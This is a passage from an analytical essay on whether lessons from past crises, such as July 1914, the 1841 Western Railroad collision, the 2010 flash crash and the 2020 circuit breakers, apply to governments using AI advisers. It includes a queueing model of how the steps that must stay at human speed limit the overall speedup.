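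Extra assumptions can narrow the range. Pearl and Bareinboim note that more transfers become possible if one assumes, for instance, that an effect runs in only one direction. If AI-assisted responders do at least as well as the best human ones, they fail no more than 10% of the time, and the overall rate lies between 10.5% and 15.5%. If dependence on AI instead makes them fail at least as often as the weakest past responders, the overall rate lies between 40.5% and 60.5%. The historical data fit both assumptions equally well, so the difference between the two ranges comes entirely from the assumptions.

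One could see AI-assisted responders as ordinary responders with unusually high capacity rather than as a new kind. Presidents have always had staff who read and summarised for them, and an AI adviser does more of the same work faster. On this view, the historical relation between capacity and failure may extend a little beyond the observed range.

Capacity is a single number and may leave out what matters most. An office that handles ten times as many documents could also depend on one supplier or have an adviser trained to please. We can't tell from past high-capacity offices how often those weaknesses lead to failure, at least when AI causes them.

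The share of unfamiliar responders also differs between findings. It would be fairly small for findings about vaccination campaigns and much larger for findings about how quickly foreign ministries read telegrams, since machines could do nearly all of that reading.

Pearl and Bareinboim's theory also assumes that researchers can observe the new population, for example by recording the ages of New Yorkers, even if they can't experiment on it. Nobody can survey the responders of a future intelligence explosion, so P*(z) has to be a forecast, with its own errors. Observations of governments that already use AI would help with the near future, but they would be a weaker guide to later years if the tools kept changing.

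### The Lucas critique

Economists have argued about a similar problem for half a century. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas criticised the practice of estimating a model of the economy from past data and then using it to simulate new policies. The equations in such a model summarise decisions people made under the old policies, based partly on what they expected the government to do. A new policy would change their expectations, and therefore their decisions and the equations. Lucas concluded that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models".

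Lucas's best-known example concerns the Phillips curve, the tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Many economists thought governments could choose among the combinations of inflation and unemployment on the curve. Lucas imagined sellers in separate markets who see the price of their own goods but can't immediately tell whether it has risen because of demand for those goods or because all prices are rising. When the price is higher than they expected, they assume some of the rise comes from extra demand and produce more.

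Suppose prices usually rise by 2% a year. In a year of 4% inflation, sellers will be surprised and produce more, so the data will show higher output in years of higher inflation. If the government then keeps inflation at 4% permanently, sellers will come to expect it, and the extra output will disappear because it depended on their surprise.

Responders might adapt to more frequent emergencies. A government that expects an emergency every week could delegate more decisions, prepare more plans or buy more AI tools than one that expects an emergency every few years. Past failure rates come mostly from the second kind of government.

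The parallel is imperfect because Lucas wrote about people changing their behavior, and AI would also change their abilities. He mentioned technological change only in a footnote, as a separate reason why a model's equations might drift. For responders in an intelligence explosion, technological change could be the main reason for drift.

Lucas accepted that the existing models forecast the near future well. He also thought economists had some hope of predicting how people would respond to "fully discussed and understood changes in rules", but not how they would respond to a series of improvised decisions. By the same reasoning, an agency with a published rule about which decisions officials may hand to AI should be easier to predict than one where each official decides privately.

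Economists at several Federal Reserve banks later tested how much the critique matters in practice. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?*, pointed out that an old relation can survive a policy change if the change is small, or if people don't form their expectations as the theory assumes. Some models built with explicit expectations, partly to withstand the critique, turned out to be less stable than simple models based on past values.

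Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, tried to measure the problem by simulation. He built artificial economies in which people look ahead, so the critique is true by construction. Halfway through each 60-year run, the central bank changed its policy by about as much as the Federal Reserve had around 1980. By one estimate he used, the Federal Reserve raised interest rates by 0.81 points for each extra point of inflation in the 1960s and 1970s, and by 1.53 points between 1987 and 1997.

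He then fitted a simple backward-looking model to the artificial data and ran a standard test for a break, which gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. The relations had changed across the forward-looking economies and policy shifts in his main simulations, but usually too little for the test to detect. It typically found the break about 6% of the time, and never more than 16%.

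Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, thought the tests were at fault. The standard test assumes that random errors are equally large before and after the break, but the American economy became much calmer after the early 1980s. In their simulations, correcting for this raised the chance of detecting the break in the inflation equation from 9% to 45%. When they applied a corrected test to American data from 1960 to 2005, they found breaks in the equations for output, inflation and interest rates, all from the early 1980s. So it's disputed whether even that shift was small enough to leave the old relations intact.

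Both sides of this dispute studied a single institution whose reaction to inflation had changed in strength. Rudebusch warned that a model that had survived past shifts might not suit shifts outside historical experience, and Estrella and Fuhrer gave a similar warning. The same caution applies to findings about overload. Governments acquired telephones, computers and much larger staffs during the twentieth century, yet leaders under pressure still seemed to focus on the near future. This is some evidence that the pattern can survive moderate changes in the responders, but much weaker evidence that it would survive a change in who, or what, does most of the reading and analysis.

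### The extrapolator's circle

To apply lessons from the Cuban Missile Crisis to a future cabinet with AI advisers, we have to know that the two groups of responders are alike in the ways that matter under pressure. But finding that out seems to require knowing how the future cabinet behaves under pressure, and if we knew that, we wouldn't need the missile crisis. The philosopher Daniel Steel called this problem the extrapolator's circle in his book *Across the Boundaries* (2007). It comes up whenever people study one thing to learn about another. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* discusses Steel's book because many difficulties in language model research seem to be questions about the limits of extrapolation.

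Steel thought that researchers could often escape the circle by comparing the two cases only at the steps where a difference is likely and would affect the result. One of his examples is aflatoxin, a poison from mould that causes liver cancer in rats but hardly ever in mice. Researchers can judge which animal is the better guide to humans by comparing how the three species break down the toxin, without having to give people cancer. Humans are more like rats at the important steps.

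In a crisis decision, information comes in, someone reads it, advisers propose and debate options, a leader chooses, and other people carry out the order. Researchers can observe most of these steps in an AI-assisted ministry during ordinary work or an exercise. They might find that AI shortens the reading but the minister still takes as long to choose. Past findings about how leaders choose would then be more likely to apply to such a ministry than past findings about how staff handle messages.

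This reduces the problem of the circle but doesn't remove it. The way rats and humans process aflatoxin changes little from one decade to the next, but a ministry's AI tools may change within months. An exercise also lacks some of the fear and exhaustion of a real crisis, and the older research suggests that people behave differently under those conditions. Someone also has to decide in advance which steps matter, which is hardest when the responders might fail in a new way.

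### The argument from precedent

A common reply is that broad patterns survive even when details change. People have coped with printing, steam power, nuclear weapons and the internet, so they will probably cope with AI. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) argues that no past transition was a true singularity, meaning a break that makes familiar laws, trends and tools of government obsolete. Makrehchi argues that disruptive shifts "eventually became governable" through new norms and institutions. The paper's cases range from the invention of writing around 3200 BCE to the internet, and include the Black Death and the exchange of people, crops and diseases between the continents after 1492.

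The reply has some merit. A pattern found among scribes, medieval towns and modern states has already held across large changes in the responders, and some of the technologies, such as writing and printing, changed the responders themselves. In the worked example's terms, a varied record covers more values of z, and so more kinds of responder, than one drawn only from telegraph-era cabinets.

However, the claim depends heavily on the word "eventually". By Makrehchi's own account, printing took decades to spread and to be governed. Arguments about overload mostly concern the period before institutions catch up, and a society that suffers enormous damage in that period can still count as an eventual success.

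The exchange after 1492 is an especially poor example of responders coping. Epidemics and conquest destroyed the Aztec and Inca empires, and other responders took their place. Makrehchi describes the massive demographic shifts as "absorbed within evolving state and market dynamics", but the states that absorbed them were mainly European.

Makrehchi expects AI's typical effects to be governable, but perhaps not its extreme risks, and doesn't claim that AI must follow the historical pattern. One test the paper suggests is how fast society absorbs the change. If labour markets, education and law adapt within years, AI continues the pattern, and if it overwhelms them within months, a break is more likely. The test is sensible, but it makes the argument from precedent depend on whether responders could keep up with a much faster driver of change, which is the question in dispute.

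People who cite July 1914 to predict overload are arguing from precedent, as are people who cite past successes to predict that responders will cope. Both have to show that the mechanism behind their cases would still operate among changed responders, and citing more cases doesn't show this.

Precedents are more useful when they show how responders coped. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, by the historian Niall Ferguson (2026), lists American industries that came under effective oversight, including electrical goods, securities, aviation and nuclear power. Ferguson wrote in June 2026 that nothing comparable yet existed for AI. He called for arms control between the United States and China, citing the nuclear competition of the late 1950s and early 1960s as a parallel.

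In two of his examples, these institutions followed a failure. The securities industry accepted regulation after the Wall Street Crash, and American nuclear utilities set up a joint safety institute after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. In both cases, the responders had years to learn from the failure before the technology changed much. AI might help a government draft new rules within days of an accident, but the systems those rules covered could also become outdated much sooner than a nuclear reactor would.

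## Have earlier technologies changed the responders as well as the crises?

The assumption that responders stay fixed was never strictly true, even of the crises that writers cite most often. By July 1914 the telegraph had already changed how foreign ministries worked. Railways and automated trading also sped up events while changing the organisations that had to control those events. In each case, it matters whether events sped up before the responders adapted, and how long they took to catch up.

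### The telegraph and diplomacy

European foreign ministries began using the telegraph in the early 1850s, and it became important to American diplomacy after a successful transatlantic cable opened in 1866. Messages that had taken weeks or months now arrived in less than a day (Steury 2004, reviewing Nickles 2003). Governments could send instructions more often and demand more reports. The public had usually formed its opinions after a crisis was over, but could now influence one as it happened. In *Under the Wire* (2003), the historian David Paull Nickles argued that faster disputes invited more emotional decisions and that public opinion often pushed governments towards war.

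The telegraph also changed the diplomats' jobs. Embassy staff had to write, encode and encipher every telegram they sent, and decipher and decode every one they received. A career that had left time for other pursuits became more than a full-time job. Britain's Foreign Office hired resident clerks in 1859 to handle its telegrams.

A larger change was in who made the decisions. An ambassador in 1800 had to use his own judgement, because his instructions could not cover every situation and new ones took weeks to arrive. Once a foreign minister's orders could arrive the same day, ambassadors lost much of this freedom. A few people in each capital now made decisions that had been spread across many embassies.

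Nickles and his reviewers disagreed somewhat about how much autonomy diplomats lost to the telegraph. According to Publishers Weekly's short notice of *Under the Wire*, Nickles concluded that telegraphy did not always deprive diplomats of their autonomy. Steury went further, thinking the loss was often "more apparent and annoying than real", since few governments would lightly ignore a senior ambassador.

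Cost also slowed the change. In November 1866, US Secretary of State William Seward sent his first enciphered telegram to France by the transatlantic cable. It cost his department $19,540.50, three times his annual salary. On 13 July 1914, an American consular official in Budapest, under orders to save money, sent his warnings of war to Washington by letter. The letter arrived on 27 July, the day before Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia.

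Diplomats came to miss the old delays, which had given governments time to consider alternatives and calm down. Ambassadors were now useful partly because consulting them made a government pause before acting, as well as adding expertise. But slow messages had also done harm. The United States declared war on Britain in June 1812, just as Britain was giving up the trade restrictions that were one of the main American grievances. News of the concession took weeks to cross the Atlantic.

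In diplomacy, faster messages arrived before the new staff and procedures for handling them. Ministries needed perhaps a decade to organise for ordinary telegraph traffic. By 1914 they had about sixty years of practice, but historians dispute whether they had ever adapted to a crisis in which all the great powers were sending telegrams at once.

### What this does to 1914 as evidence

Stephen Kern's *The Culture of Time and Space* (1983) describes how inventions such as the telegraph and telephone changed people's experience of time between 1880 and 1918. Kern argued that diplomacy failed in July 1914 partly because diplomats could not cope with the volume and speed of electronic communication. CircleID's *Telegraph 1914 to Twitter 2014* (2014) makes the same argument, citing telegrams between the Kaiser and the tsar that crossed in transit on 29 and 30 July, so that each man was answering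 a message the other had already superseded.

An early account, *The Thirteen Days* (1915) by the drama critic William Archer, similarly presented the crisis as a play in which "all the actors speak at once". Events moved at different speeds in different capitals, and a reader often couldn't tell which message answered which. Faster telegrams did not fix this and may have made it worse, because a government could send a second message before it had a reply to the first.

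There are good reasons to doubt that speed caused the war. Steury wrote of July 1914 that "speed certainly was not the issue", because Vienna took more than three weeks after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand to send Serbia an ultimatum. According to Manfried Rauchensteiner's *The First World War*, a history of the end of the Habsburg Monarchy, Austro-Hungarian leaders agreed on the ultimatum on 7 July and had it essentially ready on the 12th, but held it back because the French president, Raymond Poincaré, was about to visit St Petersburg. When they delivered it, they gave Serbia 48 hours to accept.

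The 48-hour deadline was therefore a deliberate choice by people who had just waited eleven days. The telegraph did not force them to set it, but it made such a deadline much more dangerous. Serbia could consult Russia within 48 hours only by telegraph, and the other powers could react within the same two days.

Recent historians also tend to treat the crossed telegrams between the Kaiser and the tsar as one episode among many and not as a decisive factor, according to Žukas's *Cousins on the Brink* (2026). In *July Crisis*, Otte blames a near-collective failure of statecraft by Europe's rulers. Poor statecraft and overload can occur together, but rulers who judge badly in three weeks would not necessarily judge well in six.

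All this makes 1914 weaker evidence about fixed human limits. Holsti found that messages multiplied as the crisis deepened, but the people he studied were at the centre of a telegraph network and received far more messages than a foreign minister of 1800, who had the same mental capacity. Part of their burden came from having moved decisions to the capital. A pessimist can fairly reply that sixty years of practice with the telegraph still left these ministers unprepared, though that doesn't show how they would have done with more staff or with more decisions left to their ambassadors.

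### The Western Railroad in 1841

In 1841 the Western Railroad was completing a line from Worcester, Massachusetts, to the Hudson River opposite Albany, New York. Trains ran in both directions on a single track, and no warning could travel faster than a train because American railways did not yet have the telegraph. On 5 October two passenger trains collided head-on, killing a conductor and a passenger and injuring seventeen others.

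In response, the Western divided its line into geographical divisions, each with its own managers for trains, track and repairs, who answered to a headquarters in Springfield. The company gave conductors fixed timetables and written rules, including rules for when a train was late or broke down. In *The Visible Hand* (1977), the historian Alfred Chandler considered this a turning point in the history of management and the first modern, carefully defined organisational structure in an American business.

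James Beniger used the episode in *The Control Revolution* (1986) as an early case of what he called a crisis of control, in which industry moved people and goods faster than anyone could coordinate them. He thought bureaucracy helped partly by reducing how much information anyone had to process. On the Western, a conductor didn't need to know where every other train was if all of them kept to the timetable and followed the same rule when they couldn't. Managers had already made decisions that conductors would otherwise have had to make urgently on the line.

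Here too, the faster technology came first. The Western opened its eastern section in 1839 and ran trains for about two years before the collision. The company then drew up the new structure in only a few weeks. The collision had clearly caused the deaths, and the company controlled both the trains and the rules.

The Western may also have been able to move quickly because some of the methods it needed already existed. *Imperial Origins of the Large Corporation* (2025), an article on the US Department of War, argues that the Army had developed divisions, staff hierarchies and systematic reporting decades before the railways did. Its leaders began reforming it in 1817, after the War of 1812 exposed its poor logistics, and they had to control officers and supplies across a continent. From 1824 to 1838 Congress let the Army lend its engineers to railways and other projects. The Western's chief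 engineer, George Washington Whistler, trained at West Point, the Army's academy.

If the article is right, Chandler gave the railways too much credit. This matters for adaptation because copying a structure is much quicker than inventing one. The article draws on the accounting historians Keith Hoskin and Richard Macve, who also question why the railways adopted such elaborate structures, since many early ones made money so easily that they had no need to be efficient. Hoskin and Macve argue that the structures were powerful tools for controlling workers. Safety was clearly a pressing reason at the Western in 1841, but it may not explain why this kind of management spread.

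The new structure did not end the danger either. Charles Francis Adams Jr., who had served as a Massachusetts railroad commissioner, published *Notes on Railroad Accidents* in 1879, 38 years after the collision. He had used his official accident reports to promote better brakes, signals and couplings between carriages, and he described some of these devices as "now struggling for American recognition". The Western changed its management within weeks of the collision, but American railways were much slower to buy safety equipment.

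### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

In automated trading, computer programs send orders to buy and sell, and another computer matches them. These machines made the market faster and also helped keep it under control.

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply and recovered within just over half an hour. Staff at two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated. The account in their report begins at 2:32 p.m. New York time, when a large mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

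The program was instructed to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the trading volume in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". This rule is flawed because if other traders respond to the selling by trading rapidly among themselves, volume rises and the program sells faster, even though nobody has become more willing to hold the contracts. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, worth $1.9 billion. At 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the market, less than 1% of the number that morning.

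At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where the E-mini trades, paused trading for five seconds. The safeguard detects when a chain of automatic sell orders is about to push the price beyond a set range. During the pause, traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. The exchange then reopened the market with an auction. The price stabilised almost at once and soon began to rise.

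In the last half-second before the pause, the E-mini fell 12.75 points, and about half of that fall took five milliseconds, which was too fast for any human supervisor to act in time. The exchange could respond only because people had decided beforehand what the machine should do.

The market for individual shares had no equivalent pause, and the disruption continued there. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. By 3:08, most prices had returned to normal.

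In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before it to see how intermediaries had behaved. These firms buy when there are too many sellers and sell again soon afterwards. Some were high-frequency traders, whose programs trade in very large volumes. The high-frequency traders kept the same trading pattern as prices collapsed, while the slower intermediaries changed theirs.

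The same data show that fast responders can have little capacity. Over the four days, all these firms combined never held more than 6,000 contracts, while one seller wanted to sell 75,000. They could react within a second but were unwilling to take on so much risk, so making them faster would not have helped much.

The human response took far longer than the crash. CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* records that CFTC and SEC staff released preliminary findings on 18 May and full findings on 30 September, and that an advisory committee made recommendations the following February. The official explanation of about 36 minutes of trading took nearly five months, and researchers went on disputing details such as how the large seller had placed its orders. But regulators began to act before they had a full explanation. Two weeks after the crash, the chair of the SEC told Congress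 that the agency was already working with the exchanges on pauses in the trading of individual shares.

### Circuit breakers in March 2020

The stock exchanges already had rules for halting the whole market, known as circuit breakers, which they had adopted in 1988 after the crash of October 1987. On 6 May 2010, the market did not fall far enough to trigger them. According to *Price Discovery During Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020), a post by the stock exchange IEX, the consensus was that a halt would have been better.

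In 2012 the exchanges therefore amended the rules. Falls of 7% and 13% in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close now each halt trading for 15 minutes, unless it is nearly the end of the day. A fall of 20% closes the market until the next day. No real crisis tested the new rules for almost eight years.

The COVID-19 pandemic then set off four market-wide trading halts in ten days. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group* (2021), by a group of exchanges and trading firms, gives the time of each.

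| Date in March 2020 | S&P 500 fell 7% at | Fall by the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | 12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | 5.2% |

On 16 March the halt came one second after the market opened. In each halt, the exchanges promptly stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities. The CME was slower because its staff halted the related futures by hand after hearing the announcement on a conference call. That took about a minute, and traders exchanged around 4,400 contracts in that time.

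The working group concluded that the mechanism had "worked as intended" and appeared to have calmed the market. Its members had designed or used the system, so this is partly a self-assessment. A study by the World Federation of Exchanges, the global trade body for exchanges, was similarly favourable and also came from the industry.

The academic study *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reported more mixed results. Just after trading resumed, prices were more volatile and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider. But trading volume rose, and people bought more of the shares that had fallen furthest. The study concluded that the halts helped overall.

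The table shows that a halt did not stop prices from falling, and on three of the four days the market closed below the level that had triggered the halt. The circuit breakers gave people 15 minutes to think, but investors needed to know how bad the pandemic would be and how governments would respond, and officials still had to decide on that response. The Federal Reserve cut interest rates almost to zero on Sunday 15 March, but prices still fell 12% the next day. They rose 6% on the 17th, when the Fed announced a lending facility and the Trump administration indicated support for direct payments to the public.

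A badly chosen pause can also make things worse. If investors expect trading to stop soon, some will rush to sell first. China introduced circuit breakers in January 2016 and suspended them within days, after they twice halted trading for the rest of the day. The American working group rejected a lower trigger of 5% because of the industry's earlier experience with triggers that were too low.

### More information for emergency managers

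Digital technology has changed the work of the people who coordinate responses to floods, fires and earthquakes. *Crisis Governance, Emergency Management, and the Digital Revolution*, a research review by Roberts, Misra and Tang, found that managers now receive more information, faster and from many more channels. They still have to judge how much of it is true and what matters most. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, many residents used mobile phones to ask for help, and responders felt overwhelmed and unable to assess the messages critically.

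In an American survey that the review describes, county emergency managers spent about 50 hours a week online. Those who reported more digital overload also reported more stress, and those with more stress tended to like careful, analytical thought less. The samples were small, and this kind of survey can't show that overload caused the difference.

The review also covers tools for reducing the burden, such as software that combines river gauge readings into a single picture of flood risk. These help most when someone has already defined the question. For other situations, Roberts and colleagues recommend exercises and checklists, which make experts slow down. They add that such procedures can do harm if they are inflexible. After Hurricane Katrina, for example, critics blamed a complicated chain of official steps for delays in delivering supplies to people in need.

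### Visible failures and deliberate delay

| | What became faster | How the responders changed | What came first | How long the gap lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telegraph | Messages between governments | More clerks, and more decisions made in capitals | Faster messages | About a decade for routine traffic, and possibly never closed for a major crisis |
| Western Railroad | Trains on a single track | Divisions, timetables and written rules | Faster trains | About two years until the collision, then weeks |
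| Automated trading | Orders and price changes | Automatic pauses and market-wide halts | Faster trading for shares, but the safeguard for E-mini futures | Two years from the crash to the new market-wide rules |
| Digital tools in emergencies | Reports and requests for help | More monitoring, with some filtering tools | More information | Not yet closed |

The railway and the stock exchanges changed their rules soon after an obvious failure. The E-mini pause is an exception. The exchange had installed it before the flash crash, and it worked when it was first needed that day. People can prepare for a known kind of failure if they can describe it precisely enough to write a rule for it. The stock exchanges had also prepared, but their rules didn't work in the flash crash because it differed from the crash they had planned for.

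Some of the remedies worked by slowing things down. Circuit breakers and checklists do this by design, and ambassadors did it because they were part of the process. An exchange can halt trading because it controls the computer on which everyone trades. It can also cancel mistakes, as the options exchanges did in March 2020 with about 5,000 trades completed after the halts had begun. The governments of 1914 had no such central authority, and nobody could cancel a declaration of war. The exchanges are therefore a good model for an intelligence explosion only where someone can stop all the important participants at once.

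The railway is also too simple a model because everyone agreed that the Western's trains should not collide, and the same problem came up every day. A timetable can settle that sort of problem in advance. Officials facing a new weapon or a rival's unexpected offer may disagree about the goal itself, and may face the decision only once.

The telegraph was used in decisions closer to those that worry writers on an intelligence explosion, but it did the least to help people make them. It carried the tsar's messages to Berlin within hours, but the Kaiser still had to decide whether to believe them. None of the technologies in these cases could make open-ended judgements for people. The selling program of May 2010 made thousands of trades without assessing whether it should continue, and the software in emergency offices mostly sorts and displays information for a person to interpret.

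An AI adviser can offer a judgement on such questions, so we can't infer from these cases how long responders with one would lag. They might adapt faster than the diplomats did, because they could get help with thinking as well as with messages. But the quickest adaptations followed failures that everyone could see within minutes. If an AI system gave a government bad advice about a rival's intentions, years might pass before anyone could tell, and the government might keep taking its advice in the meantime.

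## How much could AI speed up a response if some steps must stay at human speed?

An AI system that drafts a policy in minutes doesn't make the whole government that fast, because people still have to read the draft, agree to it and take responsibility for it. The human-speed share, h, is the fraction of a decision's original working time spent on steps that AI cannot or is not allowed to speed up. A simple model shows how much the overall speedup depends on h. Its numbers are only illustrative, and nobody has measured h for a government.

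The basic arithmetic is Amdahl's law, which comes from computing. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in chip design, gives the example of a stage that takes a fifth of the total time. If AI makes that stage 20 times as fast, the whole job becomes only 1.235 times as fast. Even if the stage took no time at all, the job would be only 1.25 times as fast.

### A queue of decisions

We can model a government as one office that handles one decision at a time. Decisions arrive at random, averaging λ per period, and the office can handle μ. In the basic single-server queue, the mean time from arrival to completion is 1/(μ − λ). If λ reaches μ, the backlog grows without limit.

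If decisions arrive at a rate of λ = 0.8 per period and the office can complete μ = 1 per period, a decision takes five periods on average, one of work and four of waiting. If an intelligence explosion then raises arrivals tenfold, to 8 per period, the office without help falls behind by seven decisions every period.

AI then speeds up everything outside the human-speed share by a factor s, which gives a new handling rate:

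μ = 1/(h + (1 − h)/s)

The table shows the results when s is 100.

| Human-speed share (h) | Decisions handled per period (μ) | Mean time to completion |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.8 | None: the backlog grows by 3.2 per period |
| 12% | 7.8 | None: the backlog grows by 0.2 per period |
| 11% | 8.4 | 2.4 periods |
| 10% | 9.2 | 0.85 periods |
| 9.1% | 10 | 0.5 periods |
| 5% | 16.8 | 0.11 periods |

The backlog stays bounded only if h is below about 11.6%. But if events move ten times as fast, the office also has to finish in a tenth of the time to do as well as before, which means half a period instead of five. That requires h to be about 9.1% or less.

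Near the limit, small changes have large effects. A decision takes less than one period at 10% but over 13 at 11.5%. Adding one more signature to its procedure could make an office that was coping well fall behind.

Once AI is a hundred times as fast as people, further improvements help mainly if they let it take over more of the human steps. Even infinitely fast AI would raise the two limits only to 12.5% and 10%. Slower AI would lower them sharply. With s = 10, the backlog stays bounded only if h is below 2.8%, and the office can match its old performance only if people do none of the work.

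### More hands, and fewer decisions at the top

In this model, the AI system and the person never work at the same time, but real work overlaps more. *Between Spark and Silicon* points out that the time a project takes depends on its longest chain of dependent steps and on when people are available. If AI prepares the next case while an official considers the current one, the official can still get through only 1/h cases per period, so the limit on h rises from 11.6% to 12.5%, the same limit as with infinitely fast AI.

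Adding officials helps more. With two officials who can each take any case, the limit doubles to 25%. This is realistic for benefit claims, but less so for decisions that only a president or cabinet can make.

Large teams also have to coordinate. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models teams in which each person works with AI and has to keep their output consistent with everyone else's. Under the paper's assumptions, AI that makes each person ten times as productive cuts a project's shortest possible completion time only from 100 units to 55. The best team size falls from 100 people to 18, because each person now produces more for the others to integrate.

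Leaders could instead delegate. With h at 20%, the office can handle 4.8 of the 8 decisions that arrive each period. To keep its backlog from growing, it would have to delegate just over 40% of arriving decisions to other people or AI. To match its old performance on the faster clock, it would have to delegate about 65%. These figures assume that delegated decisions never return to the office. If a quarter of them do, and each takes as long as a new one, the minimum rises from about 40% to 53%.

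### Hard decisions and linked crises

So far we have assumed that h is the same for every decision, which is unlikely. Liang divides decisions into routine ones, which AI can handle with existing knowledge, and novel ones, which need human judgement. Suppose AI makes 90% of decisions a hundred times faster and can't speed up the other 10%. The average h is still 10%, and in the table an h of 10% for every decision gave a completion time of 0.85 periods. But now the slow decisions hold up the fast ones behind them, and the mean time rises to about 6.4 periods.

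If the office put routine decisions in a separate queue, they would move quickly. The novel ones would arrive at 0.8 per period and each need one period of work. These are the conditions the office started with, so each novel decision would still take five periods, while events outside moved ten times as fast. An average h can therefore look acceptable even when AI has not sped up the decisions that people worry about most.

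Crises that affect each other are even harder to handle. An office with h at 9.1% has four open decisions on average. Suppose a person must check each new decision against every open one, and each check takes 1% of the time a whole decision used to take. Four checks raise h to about 13%, which is above the limit, so the backlog grows and later decisions need more checks. Handling each crisis separately would avoid this, but that may not be possible for a trade dispute and a military confrontation with the same rival.

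### Errors that come back

AI can also change the quality of the work. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models an office where AI writes drafts with almost no human time and a person reviews each one, but the reviewer misses some errors, which return later as repair work. The human time per decision is therefore the review time plus the expected repair time. If review takes 5% of the original working time, but one decision in ten comes back and takes as long to repair as it originally took to make, the effective h is 15%.

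Repairs also make the workload less predictable, which lengthens queues. In one of their examples, a case takes an hour of human time by hand and 51 minutes on average with AI. Most AI-assisted cases need only a half-hour review, but 15% return for long repairs. When a new case arrives every two hours on average, their formula gives a mean wait before work starts of 33 minutes by hand and 42 minutes with AI. When nine cases arrive every ten hours, AI instead shortens the wait, from about five hours to three. Even error-prone AI is therefore most likely to shorten the queue when responders are overloaded.

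The danger is that reviewers will check less. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, every minute spent on one draft delays all the others, so a busy reviewer does best by letting more drafts through unread. In one simulation, making risky drafts more common raised the reviewer's cutoff for checking a draft from an 11% chance of error to 33%. This happens without laziness or misplaced trust in machines, and it would be worst in a crisis, when there are more cases and they are harder.

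Whether AI improves quality depends on the task. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) reports a field experiment in which people using AI finished a document task 34% faster than a control group, with 17% higher quality scores. On a data task they were no faster, and their quality scores were 12% lower. The gains were largest on the simpler questions. The sizes of these effects may be out of date because the tools are, but a single speed-up factor would have hidden the difference between the two tasks.

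### How close anyone has come to measuring h

The best clue comes from one step in a British policy review. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency*, its tool Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water sector into themes in about two hours, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. The announcement doesn't give the time needed to sort them by hand, but the checking would exceed 11.6% of that time only if people could sort each response in under 14 seconds. If they took a minute each, the checking would be less than 3%.

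So the human-speed share of this step was probably well below the model's limit. The government built the tool and has an interest in praising it, but it also compared the tool's results with those of human reviewers. On a common measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, the tool scored 0.79 and 0.82 against two groups of experts, while human reviewers scored 0.74 against each other.

But sorting responses is only one part of a review, and one of the easiest to automate. The team also read stakeholders' responses manually and in detail, and people still had to decide what to recommend. The government has not published how many hours those steps took.

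A wider estimate covers more types of work but measures only how much of it AI could support. *Mapping the potential* (Onslow, Poletaev and colleagues, 2025) matched records of how British public sector workers spend their time to the abilities of AI systems. It found that AI could support activities taking up about 41% of that time, from 33% in healthcare to 49% in education. If AI made all of that work instantaneous and left the rest unchanged, h would be 59% and the public sector would work 1.7 times as fast. But AI support might save a lot of time on an activity or very little, and AI systems have improved since the study.

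Actual savings in office work have been much smaller. In a trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, the UK government found that civil servants each saved nearly two weeks a year, or about 4% of their time. They were using one tool in their existing jobs, and an agency that redesigned its procedures around AI could save far more.

American officials have made bolder claims. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that a presenter at the US Department of Transportation had told staff that Google's Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. Taken literally, this claim puts h between 10% and 20%. In the model, responders cope at the low end of that range and are hopelessly overloaded at the high end. The Daily Beast's *DOGE Goons Use AI to Delete Hundreds of Federal Regulations* reported that a presentation by the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's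 cost-cutting initiative, claimed AI would cut the labour of removing regulations by 93%, which would make h about 7%.

These figures come from promoters and cover only drafting and paperwork, which can be a small part of the total time. The Transportation Department's general counsel thought Gemini should produce a draft rule in 20 minutes, but he set a target of 30 days to get from an idea to a draft ready for White House review.

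To measure h properly, researchers would have to time every step from the first warning to the final action, with and without AI, and include the time spent on later repairs. They would also need to do this for novel decisions, because a low h for routine decisions is little evidence of a low h in a crisis.

### Why some steps are slow

Some steps are slow because people need time to understand something new. A minister can't take responsibility for a decision without understanding it. A good AI adviser might explain it faster than a human one, but the minister still has to follow the explanation. Checking an AI's work can be just as slow. In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), the lawyer Jordan Ascher writes that an agency lawyer can easily check an AI's claim that a rule fits one court case, but might have to repeat the whole search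 to check that the rule fits all relevant precedent. Ascher concludes that agencies should use AI only as fast as their staff can oversee it.

This limit can change. Liang notes that when a machine can test the result, as with software or a mathematical proof, people may have very little left to check. It is hard to think of a similar test for whether to accept a rival's offer of a truce.

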